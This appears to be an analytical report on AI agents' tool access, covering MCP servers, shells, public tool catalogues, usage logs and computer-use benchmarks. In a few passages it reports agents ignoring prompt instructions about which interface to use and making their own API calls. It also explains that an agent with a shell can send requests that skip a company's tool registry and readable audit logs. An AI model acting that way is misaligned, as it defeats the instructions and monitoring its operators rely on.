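Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, designed an MCP server around this kind of flexibility. Cloudflare's API has over 2,500 endpoints, each an address and method for one kind of request. Carey explains in *Code Mode* that the company at first published a separate MCP server for each product, with a fixed set of tools, and could not keep up with the API. It then built one server for the whole API with just two tools, "search" and "execute".

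Both tools take a short program as input. In Carey's example, a user asks an agent to protect a website against a flood of malicious traffic. After checking the documentation, the agent uses "search" to run a program that searches the API description for endpoints with firewall rules in their addresses. The server returns ten of the 2,500 endpoints. The agent runs another search to find the name of the setting for this type of attack. It then calls "execute" twice, first with a program that lists the website's existing rules and then with one that fetches their details. So far, it has made four tool calls, and it can change the rules in the same way.

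This design is meant to save space in the model's context. Carey estimates that descriptions of the two tools take up about 1,000 tokens, while a conventional server for the same API would need 1.17 million, or roughly 470 per endpoint. According to Carey, 1.17 million tokens was more than the most advanced models could hold.

A catalogue of public tools, such as Stein's, would count two tools for this server. If the server had one tool per endpoint, the catalogue would count over 2,500, although an agent with the same permissions could perform the same operations through either design. If Cloudflare added 100 endpoints, the count would rise by 100 with one tool per endpoint and stay at two with the actual design. Counting servers instead of tools wouldn't help much. If Cloudflare withdrew its older product servers because the new one covers them all, the number of servers would fall and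 agents would lose nothing. As with Google's calendar tools, the count also doesn't show which permissions an agent has, since users choose those when they connect it.

Tools like Cloudflare's are neither clearly general-purpose nor clearly narrow-purpose. They belong to one service, and their programs run in a sandbox that cannot contact other sites by default, so "execute" is much more limited than a code interpreter with open internet access. But within that service, they allow almost anything. The same is true of ERPNext's seven tools and the general API tool in the ServiceNow study. A count could be adjusted by marking such tools as broad, but someone would then have to look up which operations each one allows, and the number of tools would no longer matter.

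The number of tools listed for the model can change even when the server stays the same. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) connected GitHub's official MCP server, which has 44 tools, to five agent programs. Four of them sent the model all 44 descriptions with every request. The fifth, Hermes, sent only seven descriptions in total. Two of the seven described tools for looking up GitHub's operations and calling them by name, so the model could still use all 44.

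### Adding 158 tools to an agent with a screen

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) added a long list of tools to agents that could already control a whole desktop. Its 361 tasks involve ordinary programs such as LibreOffice and the code editor VS Code. In one condition, agents could only use actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling. In the other, they could also use 158 MCP tools, with a filter that showed them only the tools for the program they were using.

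The tools usually helped, but by very different amounts. With a limit of 50 steps per task, the success rate of OpenAI's o3 rose from 12.8% to 25.2% and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13.3% to 27.2%. Claude 4 Sonnet, which was much better with the screen alone, rose from 40.1% to 43.3%. Qwen2.5-VL barely improved with the tools and took more steps with them. These models are from 2025, and the gains may well be smaller for newer ones that handle screens better.

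The tools mostly raised the agents' success rate on tasks they could already attempt through the screen. For example, installing an extension in VS Code takes at least four steps with the mouse and keyboard but only one with a tool, so the agent has fewer chances to make a mistake. The tools may also suit this benchmark better than typical tools would. Jia and colleagues made 72 of their candidate tools from code that o3 had written to solve the benchmark's tasks, though reviewers removed any that were useful for only one task.

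The paper's "tool invocation rate", which never exceeds 36.3%, counts only tasks that the agent completed and for which it correctly chose whether to use a tool. An agent that called the right tool and then failed the task adds nothing to the rate, so the low figure doesn't mean that agents ignored the tools most of the time. The paper's other figures allow a better estimate of tool use. Of the tasks where a tool would help, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 42.4% in total and 35.3% with a tool, so it used tools in about 83% of its successes. For the other models tested with the 50-step limit, the share ranges from about 62% to 86%. These figures don't show how often the models used tools in failed attempts.

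The agent completed fewer tasks when it could choose from more tools. When the researchers removed the filter and showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools on every task, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5% with a limit of 15 steps. They attribute the drop to the long tool descriptions, which seem to have made the model less likely to use tools. The size of the drop is uncertain because this was one test of one model, and shuffling the order of the tools changed its score by 2.2 points.

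### The same operations through different interfaces

In the ServiceNow study, the agents differed in which operations they could perform and how they had to express them. Three later experiments tried to keep the operations the same and vary only the interface.

In August 2026, Alier Forment and colleagues tested agents on one task in a private GitHub repository, a store for a software project. The agent had to find an issue, create a branch, apply a patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. Some agents had GitHub's MCP server and others had GitHub's command-line program. In each group, 3 of 19 runs failed, and 25 of 29 succeeded in a set of repeated runs, though samples this small could miss a moderate difference. Costs varied far more, mostly with the agent program around the model. Two simple programs that don't support MCP completed all eight of their runs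 in the main experiment. This is fairly strong evidence that an agent doesn't need an integration for this kind of work, but GitHub has an unusually good command-line program, and the result might be different for a service without one.

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, describes a much larger experiment, with 11,700 runs on coding problems. It compares six sets of tools that allow much the same operations, from a shell alone to a shell with added tools for searching and editing files. For a given model, success rates were again similar across the sets, but reliability differed. The weakest model's chance of solving a given problem nine times out of nine was 2.0% with the shell alone and 9.4% with the added search and editing tools. A longer list can therefore make an agent more reliable even if every added tool repeats something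 the shell can do.

Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, found that a model's success can depend on whether it gets the same actions as MCP tools or as typed commands. They tested six models in three text-based simulations: a household, an online shop and a set of science experiments. Within each simulation, both versions had the same list of permitted actions, and the same software checked and carried them out. In the household, Qwen3-14B scored 56.7% with commands and 20.1% with MCP tools. In the shop, it did slightly better with MCP tools, at 64.4% against 59.5%.

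That 37-point difference is an outlier. Over the 18 combinations of model and simulation, the median difference was about 4 points, with commands ahead in ten cases and MCP tools in eight, so neither interface was better in general. Some of the failures happened because a model chose a valid action but wrote it in a form that the software couldn't read. When Shi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose an action first and then correct only its format, its scores rose by up to 9 points. The permitted actions were the same throughout, so the agents differed in how often they succeeded even though they had the same reach.

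It is harder to hold an agent to one interface outside a simulation. Before their main experiment, Alier Forment and colleagues ran 21 trials in which agents had GitHub's MCP tools as well as other ways to reach the repository. Agents used only the MCP tools in six trials and only the shell in another six. Some agents wrote their own requests to GitHub's API. Telling them in the prompt which interface to use made little difference. For the main experiment, the researchers gave the MCP server its own credential and left the shell with none, so that GitHub's command-line program would fail if an agent tried it. In one setup, a configuration mistake gave the MCP server the name of its credential instead of the credential itself. The model still saw all 44 GitHub tools, but GitHub refused every call.

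## What do public tool counts show, and what do they miss?

Researchers chose each agent's tools in those experiments, but companies and users choose them in ordinary use. Outsiders can study these choices by counting the tools that people publish and install, or by reading logs of what agents did. Stein's catalogue of public tools is a very large count, and researchers published several large sets of logs in 2026 that can be compared with it.

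### How Stein found and sorted the tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects that had at least one star (a user's mark of approval) and mentioned "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or README (the text that introduces a project). Adding servers from Smithery, a public directory of MCP servers, brought the total to 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. The final catalogue has 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, or about nine tools per server.

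The same model then labelled each tool by what it does, using a taxonomy that NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published in August 2025. Perception tools, such as web search and database queries, read information. Reasoning tools, such as calculators and memory stores, help the model work something out or remember it. Action tools change something outside the model. CAISI lists seven types of action tool: tools for logging in, using a computer, running code, working with software such as calendars, controlling physical devices, contacting people and dealing with other agents.

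Stein also labelled each server general-purpose if it gives access to an open environment, such as the web, and narrow-purpose if it gives access to a constrained one, such as a single company's API. Every tool on a server gets the server's label. Besides shells and browsers, general-purpose tools include those that can open any file on a computer, although such tools can't contact an outside service by themselves. Cloudflare's two broad tools, however, would presumably count as narrow-purpose because they belong to one company's service.

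Stein adapted this division from a second CAISI table, which sorts agents by their permissions (read-only, constrained write or write) and by whether their environment is trusted. In that table, a coding agent in a trusted repository has the same write permission as a computer-use agent, but the computer-use agent works in an untrusted environment. The table comes closer to describing reach than a list of functions does. But readers can't tell from a README where an agent belongs in the table, because whoever deploys the agent decides its permissions and where it runs.

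### Few general-purpose tools, many downloads

Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. The registries had data for 3,854 of the servers, which offer 42,498 of the tools. The table compares each kind of tool's share of the whole catalogue with its share of downloads.

| Kind of tool | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
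|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose | 14.3% | 45.4% |
| Narrow-purpose | 85.7% | 54.6% |

General-purpose tools make up about one in seven published tools but almost half of downloads. Their share of monthly downloads rose from 41% to 50% between November 2024 and February 2026. Their share of published servers stayed at about 21% over the same period, so server counts alone don't show the shift.

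These figures also imply that general-purpose servers average about six tools each, compared with about ten for narrow-purpose servers. Counting tools rather than servers therefore gives general-purpose servers less weight.

Action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65%. (Stein's lay summary gives the starting figure as 24%.) The rise came at first from tools for particular programs, and later mostly from browser and computer use tools. Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose even more, from 21% to 71%. About 94% of general-purpose downloads were of servers that could take actions, while 95% of downloaded perception tools were narrow-purpose.

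### How reliable the download figures are

Download counts measure installations, not tool calls. In Stein's data, a download typically happens when someone adds a server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine. A company that starts a new machine for every task may download the same server hundreds of times a day, while a developer who installed it once and uses it daily is counted once.

The table's tool shares also cover all 19,388 servers, while its download shares cover only the fifth with download data. That fifth probably includes too few of the heavily used narrow-purpose servers. Companies can host servers for their own products, as Google does for Calendar, so users can connect without downloading anything. Connectors built into chatbots leave no downloads either. But a server that controls the user's own browser or desktop usually has to run on the user's machine. The 45.4%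 may therefore overstate general-purpose tools' share of MCP use.

The study also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If someone installs a server with 20 action tools and one perception tool, the action tools account for 20 of the 21 counted uses, even if the agent only uses the perception tool.

Another weakness is the generality label. Six people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning each labelled 100 servers, and they agreed with Claude 72% of the time. The study reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.3 for this label. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually call 0.3 "fair". The labels for perception, reasoning and action scored much higher, at 0.7.

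A few wrong labels could change the percentages a lot, because the top 13 servers account for 79.3% of the npm downloads and 42.9% of those on PyPI. But some of the most popular servers are easy to label. Stein names Playwright's browser server as one of those behind the trend, and a web browser is clearly general-purpose. The shift towards general-purpose tools is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

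An earlier analysis of 2,874 MCP servers, published in September 2025 by the technology publisher O'Reilly (2025), supports this. It used GitHub stars as a rough measure of popularity. The ten most popular servers had 45.7% of all stars, and two of them, Browser Use (61,000 stars) and Playwright's server (18,425), control browsers. The analysis suggests that developers choose browsers because many services have no usable API or restrict access to it. Stars are an even weaker sign of use than downloads, since people also give them to projects they merely like.

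### Tools that the catalogue misses or counts too often

The most important omission is the shell that comes with a coding agent. AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* lists the file system, shell commands and MCP as the ways that agent can act. A user who never installs an MCP server still has the first two. The counts also omit browsers that come with an agent product.

A shell also gives the agent access to the command-line programs on the machine. A developer's laptop may already have GitHub's program for managing projects and Google's for managing cloud servers, both logged in. These programs are not in the catalogue because they are not MCP servers, but each can do much of what a published server for the same company does.

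Agents can also write tools when they need them. Zechner had Claude write a tool for extracting cookies, and built another that lets him click on part of a web page to show the agent what he means. He keeps such scripts in a folder where any of his agents can find them. Stein warns that tool tracking will stop being useful if agents build their own tools as needed. But agents also help write tools that developers publish. The share of new MCP servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

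That trend may inflate the catalogue, because a server that takes little work to write can be worth writing even if few people use it. The number of public tools grew about 36-fold in just over a year, from roughly 4,900 to 177,000. Monthly downloads grew even faster, from 80,000 to 14 million, but most of the npm downloads went to a few servers. A server on GitHub needed only one star to be included, so the catalogue may contain thousands of servers that nobody runs.

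Many servers also duplicate one another. Stein removed repeated entries for the same server, but if three developers each publish a server for Google Calendar, the count includes all three. An agent connected to all three can perform few operations that it couldn't perform with the best one. The analysis in O'Reilly found unofficial servers even among the ten most popular, including one for the design program Figma and one for the 3D program Blender. If a company later releases an official server for such a program, the count rises, but agents may not gain any new operations.

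The catalogue relies on developers' descriptions of their servers to list tools, and these can be wrong, as the ServiceNow server's configuration file was. A count of public tools can therefore overcount some tools and undercount others, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### What agents call when they work

Logs avoid some of these problems because they record calls instead of installations. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public set, with 28.5 million tool calls from 635,886 sessions on GitHub's cloud agent platform, where agents work on software projects in temporary sandboxes. The sessions ran from May 2025 to September 2026, and nearly all used GitHub's own Copilot agent.

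File operations such as viewing and editing made up 39.9% of the calls, and shell use made up 37.4%. Another 14.2% were for setup and reporting progress, 3.8% were for GitHub operations such as reading issues and posting comments, and 2.1% were for reviewing and scanning code. The remaining 2.6% includes browser calls, planning, memory and delegation to other agents. Copilot's cloud agent has had a browser by default since July 2025, which covers most of this period, but the agent seldom used it. Richards and colleagues don't give a separate figure for MCP tools.

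*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 2 million tool calls from developers who used Claude Code, Codex and other coding agents and agreed to publish their logs. About 46% of the calls were shell commands, and only 1.4% were to MCP tools that users had installed. Even network commands in the shell, such as `curl` and `ssh` (which connects to another computer), were slightly more common, at 1.6%.

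The share of calls that used the shell to reach other systems is probably well above 1.6%, but the categories are too broad to work out a figure. The 1.6% may include some calls that shouldn't count, because some network commands only test a connection and `curl` can also send requests to a program on the same machine. But agents can also reach outside systems through other commands. Another 10.5% of calls ran Git or GitHub's command-line program, which agents often use to publish their work at the end of a turn. A further 5.9% ran Python, Node.js and various build tools, and a Python script can send any request that `curl` can.

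The developers in this dataset may not be typical. They had all installed a new logging program from a company called Entire, and about 16% of the sessions came from Entire's own code repository. If a developer abandoned all of an agent's work, the log usually didn't enter the dataset.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers fewer developers but more of what each of them did. It contains 432,510 tool calls from 43 people's day-to-day use of Claude Code and Codex, mostly for research on computer systems. Claude Code called 54 different tools, but the three most common, which run commands, read files and edit files, accounted for more than 80% of its calls. Codex called 31, and its top three accounted for 95%. According to the timing data, at least 86% of Codex's calls either ran a command or dealt with one already running. Zhu and colleagues removed the text of the commands to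 protect privacy, so the published data doesn't show which services the agents contacted.

All three sets cover coding, where a shell is likely to do well. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* reports that software engineering accounts for about half of the tool calls on Anthropic's public API, while customer service, sales, finance and online retail account for only a few percentage points each. In Stein's data, tools for software development and IT make up 90% of downloads. The two categories aren't identical, but the gap suggests that downloads overrepresent developers, as logs from coding agents do by design.

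*APEX-Harm* (2026) provides some evidence from office work. It tested the safety of agents in shared workspaces with documents, spreadsheets, chat, mail and a calendar. The agent, which ran on Gemini 3.8, had MCP servers for all of these and one for running code. In 180 runs in which it was under attack, it made 8,700 direct calls to these servers, and 87.6% of them were to run code. Only 3.0% went to the spreadsheet server and 0.1% to the calendar, because the agent mostly used Python to search files and inspect spreadsheets. Agents might choose differently when nobody is attacking them, but the result suggests that they prefer code outside programming too, even when the code interpreter is on an MCP server rather than in a shell that comes with the agent.

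In both the logs and the downloads, people and agents seem to rely on a few broad tools, but the tools differ. Browser and computer use tools drove the growth in downloads, while the logs contain mostly file operations and shell commands. This is partly because coding agents come with a shell, so their users don't need to download one. The logs also depend on the kind of work the agent does. An agent that books flights in a browser would leave very different logs, and no public set of comparable size covers such use.

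Even a complete log would count calls, not their effects. A shell command that starts a script to change 3,000 records would appear as one call, just like a command that prints the date. The 87.6% figure for running code in *APEX-Harm* likewise leaves out the operations each program performed.

### Why developers disagree about MCP

Some developers whose agents have a shell have concluded that they rarely need MCP servers. Zechner (2025) argued in *MCP vs CLI* that something simpler could replace many of them. His main example was GitHub's server, which duplicates functions of GitHub's command-line program. He wrote that agents usually do much worse with the server than with the program. Willison, who tested ChatGPT's container, also favours command-line programs for this kind of work.

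One complaint is that MCP tools take up space in the model's context. Zechner measured the tool descriptions on two popular browser servers at 13,700 and 18,000 tokens, or 6.8% and 9.0% of Claude's context window at the time. The instructions for his own browser scripts took 225 tokens, because the model could already run commands and write code. But Cloudflare's two-tool server avoids most of this overhead. *AI Agent Tool Use in 2026* (2026), an engineer's comparison of the options, cites a similar result from Anthropic, which cut token use by 98.7% on one workflow by having the agent write code instead of calling tools directly.

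Zechner also complains that MCP servers are hard to change. A developer and the agent have to understand the code of somebody else's server before they can add a function to it, while adding a small script is much quicker.

He also tested his own preference by writing a program that lets agents control debuggers and other terminal software, and publishing it both as an MCP server and as a command-line program. Claude Code then tried three tasks ten times with each version and with two standard alternatives. He later summarized that both approaches "can be efficient if you take care", which is milder than his remarks about GitHub's server. This summary also fits the GitHub experiment by Alier Forment and colleagues, in which the server and the command-line program had the same number of failures.

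Zechner accepts that MCP is the better choice in some cases. Some services have no convenient command-line program, and some agents have no shell. An MCP server can also keep track of a session more easily than a program that restarts with every command.

Another reason for companies to prefer MCP is login. Fivenines' *Plug an AI agent into your monitoring* advertises an MCP server for a service that monitors other companies' computers. Each user approves the connection once in the browser, without copying a token into a file, and can revoke it with one click. The agent gets 50 tools that read data and 27 that take actions, none of which can delete anything, and it can never do more than the user's role allows. A shared token in an environment variable offers none of this. But command-line programs can also ask each user to log in, so the advantage comes from how the login works, not from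 MCP alone.

Central control is another reason. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises companies to keep a registry of approved tools, with an owner and a version for each, and to allow only registered tools in production. In its most advanced arrangement, a new tool must pass automated checks on its permissions and monitoring before any agent can call it. A company can write such rules quite easily for a "create invoice" tool, but much less easily for a shell, because it would have to anticipate every command that might create an invoice.

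MCP servers also make it easier to limit and review what agents do. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, allows 5,000 tool calls a day on its MCP server by default. It stores usage data for 120 days, including prompts that led to tool calls. A record of tool calls is easier to read than a record of shell commands. An entry such as "delete event" shows which operation the agent asked for, while a shell entry may show only that the agent ran a script. A reviewer then has to find the script and work out what it did.

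These controls are useful, but they apply only to calls that go through the server. If the agent also has a shell, a network path and a token for the same service, it can send requests directly, without registry approval. The case for MCP is therefore strongest for agents that have no shell, or whose shell has no credentials for the service.

The disagreement affects what a tool count can show. If developers replace MCP servers with command-line programs, the public count may fall even though their agents can do just as much as before. If a bank requires every agent to use its private registry, the public count won't change, but the bank's internal list will describe its agents quite well because the bank has blocked the other routes.

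### What counts are good for

Despite these problems, counts of public tools have some advantages over the alternatives. Stein compares them with searches of company websites, surveys, and usage data from the companies that run agents. Surveys can reach the companies a regulator cares about, but they take months or years. Usage data could show what agents really do, but it is private, and someone has to negotiate access. The catalogue uses public data in a standard format, so a program can update it every month.

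Public tools can also appear months before companies release their own. A developer published an unofficial Google Calendar server on GitHub on December 5, 2024. Anthropic added a calendar connector to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same in August. Stein gives a similar example from finance, where a server for a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025 and an official one followed in April.

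Two examples can't show how good the forecasts are, because we would also need to know how many of the other servers led to nothing. Anthropic had released computer use six weeks before the calendar server appeared, so an agent with a logged-in browser could already have tried to change a calendar, however clumsily. The server is better evidence of demand than of a new capability, because somebody wanted the connection enough to build it.

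Stein also sorted the catalogue's tools by sector, matching them to O*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks that rates how much workers' decisions affect others. Most action tools belong to occupations with medium stakes, such as managing computer systems, but some high-stakes financial occupations have more tools than expected from the general pattern. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute developed this monitoring with the Bank of England, which wants early warning of agents that move money.

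A count can serve that purpose without measuring reach. A regulator who sees hundreds of new cryptocurrency payment tools has good reason to start asking banks and developers questions, even if most of the tools have no users. Narrow-purpose tools are particularly informative because their descriptions say what they are for. A browser's catalogue entry doesn't show whether it is used to send cryptocurrency, order food or download malware.

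Stein therefore warns that if the trend towards general-purpose tools continues, tool tracking will reveal less and less about which sectors are adopting agents. General-purpose tools already accounted for half of monthly downloads when the study's data ended in February 2026, not counting the shells that came with the agents. Stein proposes also tracking skills, the written instructions that tell agents how to use such tools for a particular job.

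## Can an agent do everything a person at a computer can?

Much of the growth in downloads came from tools that let an agent use a browser or a whole desktop. The companies behind such agents make large claims for them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the model was meant to use browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs as a person would, so that developers would not have to build an integration for each one. The strongest version of the claim is that an agent with a screen, mouse and keyboard can reach any system a person can.

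An agent may be unable to do something a person at a computer can, either because it lacks the skill to operate the software or because the system blocks it even when it operates the software well. The main benchmarks for computer use test the agent's skill and mostly leave out whether systems would block it.

### What the OSWorld tests ask for

OSWorld, released in 2024, gives an agent 369 tasks on a real desktop, and a script checks the files and settings it leaves behind. Only about 12% of the tasks need more than 20 steps. One of the short ones, described by the research group Epoch AI, is to fill the background of an image with green without touching the object in front. One of the long ones takes 104 steps and involves grading multiple-choice exams and entering the marks in a spreadsheet.

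When the test came out, the best model tested completed about 12% of these tasks. By August 2026, the top system on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which uses a corrected version of the test, scored 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% using the screen alone, with no text outline of the page and no way to run code as a separate action. Skill is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for agents on jobs that take a person a couple of minutes.

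XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the original OSWorld, released a much harder successor on June 26, 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours of active work. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It follows a tutorial in a PDF, works through an old reimbursement site, finds the right amount among messy receipts and traces the order through an email account and a bank. Partway through, a new email changes the task. The documents also contain an inconsistency that the agent can only resolve by asking the user, who is simulated by a program.

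The test has two scores, which people often confuse. Epoch AI explains that full completion is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, so an agent that forgets one document but otherwise files the claim correctly may get around 96% on the partial score for that task and no credit for full completion.

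### Scores since June 2026

The best agent at the test's release was Claude Opus 4.8, with 20.6% full completion. The table shows both scores since then, using results from the test's makers, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page (Snorkel helped develop the test) and Steel.dev, which tracks published results and the conditions they were obtained under. The two columns measure different things, so their numbers can't be compared with each other.

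| Agent | Reported by | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The test's makers | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Sai | Simular, its developer | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower run | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Snorkel AI | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher run | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% |

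Full completion has roughly doubled in a few months, but not all of the increase comes from better models. Snorkel lists two runs of Opus 5 with the same effort setting and method of calling tools, and their scores are 13 points apart. XLANG Lab changed some tasks and their grading in an August release, which may be the reason. If the lower run used the June tasks, better models account for about 11 of the 24 points gained since June, and the revision accounts for most of the rest. Anthropic also modified the tasks and grading for its Fable 5.1 run. Vellum, a software company, reports Anthropic's figures for three Anthropic models on the August release, which show a steady but much smaller rise than the table suggests: 36.1% full completion for Fable 5, 39.6% for Opus 5 and 41.7% for Fable 5.1.

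Sai's results show why the columns need to stay separate. Sai beats Muse Spark 1.3 on the partial score but trails it by 11 points on full completion. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, mistook Sai's 73% partial score for a success rate. Cross concluded that roughly three-quarters of such tasks could run without human intervention, but by Simular's own count the agent finished 28.25% of them.

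Opus 5 completes 44.3% of tasks and has an average score of 77.7% across all of them, so it must average about 60% on the ones it doesn't finish. The same calculation gives 43% for Opus 4.8. Newer agents therefore finish more tasks and also get further into the rest.

The newest results are on another version of the benchmark, OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports partial scores on the offline set of 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Opus 5.5 and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's score should be compared with the 83.5% that Fable 5.1 gets on the same set, not with Fable 5.1's 77.9% on the older one. These partial scores don't measure how many tasks the agent finished.

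GPT-6.2 Astra leads Agents' Last Exam, a different test of long professional workflows. Snorkel AI lists the model's pass rate on version 1.1 as 47.5%, just ahead of Fable 5.2 at 46.9%. The rate counts only full passes, so the model failed to fully complete more than half of the tasks.

Agents have also become faster. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model took about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task in a simulation of response times, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A person takes a median of 1.6 hours but would presumably finish the task more often.

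### Where agents go wrong

A final score doesn't show whether an agent misread the request or just missed a button. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) broke 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which have to be completed in order, and had people label the steps of sample runs. A language model then judged new runs. It agreed with people 94.1% of the time about whether the agent had completed a subgoal, close to the 95.6% rate at which two people agreed with each other.

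Claude Opus 4.8 completed every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of the tasks, and Opus 5 in 75.7%, a difference of about six tasks. This measures full completion, but on much shorter tasks than those in OSWorld 2.0.

The step-by-step results suggest that the best agents handle a mouse and keyboard well. About 92.5% of Opus 4.8's clicks and 92.6% of its keyboard actions moved the task forward. For moving and dragging the pointer, the rate was 74.3%, up from 41.0% for its predecessor. Weaker models still have trouble with basic actions. Only 39.0% of MiniMax M3's clicks moved the task forward, and it sometimes missed the "x" when trying to close a window.

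Better agents waste effort in more unusual ways. Opus 5, for example, once spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal. Agents also differed greatly in how long they kept trying to complete impossible subgoals, such as selecting an option that the menu lacked. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each, while Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports similar causes of failure on longer tasks. The agents could click and write code, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. Their rate of full completion fell almost to zero on the longest workflows.

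Some recorded failures, however, are caused by errors in the test. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) used two language models and two groups of human reviewers to re-examine 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 16 runs the agent had done the task but the checker rejected a valid answer, and in 7 the task was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, required the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

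The 15.3% is a share of failed runs only, so correcting the errors would raise agents' scores by less than 15 points. For the original OSWorld the share was 17.5%, or 10 of 57. An agent that scores 86% fails 14% of the time, and if 17.5% of those failures were wrongly scored, correcting them would raise its score by about two and a half points. The share probably grows as agents improve, because a better agent fails fewer of the sound tasks and just as many of the broken ones. Dong and colleagues did not look for the opposite error, where a checker passes a run that should have failed, and they took no runs from OSWorld 2.0.

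### Is computer use solved?

Steelman Labs published *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) in July, with evidence from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Furze wrote *Computer Using AI is Solved* (2026) on September 6, just after the releases of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The two disagree partly because they are discussing different models.

Steelman Labs cites the 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and a best result of 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam. It thinks larger models and more tokens are a dead end, because agents are so bad at using interfaces that they avoid them. In its example, GPT-5.5 had to book a hotel suite and sent the reservation straight to the site's internal API instead of filling in the form. The company is developing a separate model to handle the mouse and keyboard, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis.

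Since July, general-purpose models have scored well above both of those scores, even allowing for changes to the tests, which counts against the "dead end" part of the claim. Clicking also seems unlikely to be the bottleneck in ordinary office software, since Opus 4.8's clicks often succeeded and many failures came from planning and checking. Steelman Labs has a stronger case for interfaces that need quick reactions. It cites WebGames, a set of small browser challenges that people pass more than 95% of the time and models much less often. An agent that looks at one still image at a time has difficulty catching a moving target.

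Whether GPT-5.5 books the room through the form or the API doesn't affect what it can reach. The route matters only when software has just one, as with the workflow editor that the terminal agents in the ServiceNow study could not use.

Furze says that computer use is solved "for the most part", based on his own experience of regularly having Claude manage parts of his website, update course materials and do business administration in his browser. Those are real tasks, but Furze knows what the results should look like and can step in, so they demand less of an agent than finishing a 1.6-hour workflow alone. OpenAI doesn't treat the matter as closed either. Its *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (October 2026) names specialised business software as the company's next goal and describes working with a contract-management firm to train for it.

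Both titles overstate the case. Agents can now do most short computer tasks and under half of the long ones, though the share of long tasks they can do is rising quickly. None of the remaining failures described so far permanently prevents an agent from using a system, since a better model with the same tools and logins could avoid them.

### When the other side refuses

OSWorld 2.0 uses its own copies of 31 services, including email, banking and team chat, partly to avoid the anti-bot blocks on the real ones. It therefore can't measure how often live websites block agents. An agent that books a room on the copy might be blocked on the real site.

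A barrier puts an operation outside an agent's reach if the agent would still fail with perfect skill. Otherwise, the barrier only lowers the agent's success rate.

Bot detection usually belongs to the second kind. Websites check a visitor's network address, browser and pattern of activity, and refuse visitors that look automated. The agent's request reaches the site but is refused, so the agent lacks authority, even on a public page that requires no password. Detection is also inconsistent. If a site blocks the agent on three visits out of ten, the page is still within reach but the success rate falls, whereas blocking every visit closes that route however capable the model is.

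A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, is harder to classify. It tests skill to the extent that the visitor has to read distorted letters or pick out traffic lights. But some versions rely mainly on signals about the visitor, like other bot detection. If the agent hands the puzzle to the user, it can complete the operation only while the user is there, as with an action that needs approval.

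The audit by Dong and colleagues offers limited evidence of how often websites block agents. One of its five benchmarks, AssistantBench, sends agents to the open web. Of the 23 AssistantBench failures audited, 5 came from broken tasks, with causes that included CAPTCHAs and search engines that no longer worked. In one, an agent looking for somewhere to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. These figures don't give the rate at which websites block agents, because they leave out successful runs, include sites that had stopped working, and rest on only five cases. Measuring that rate would require counting all visits by site and by the network the agent came from, because a site may treat a browser on someone's laptop differently from one in a data centre.

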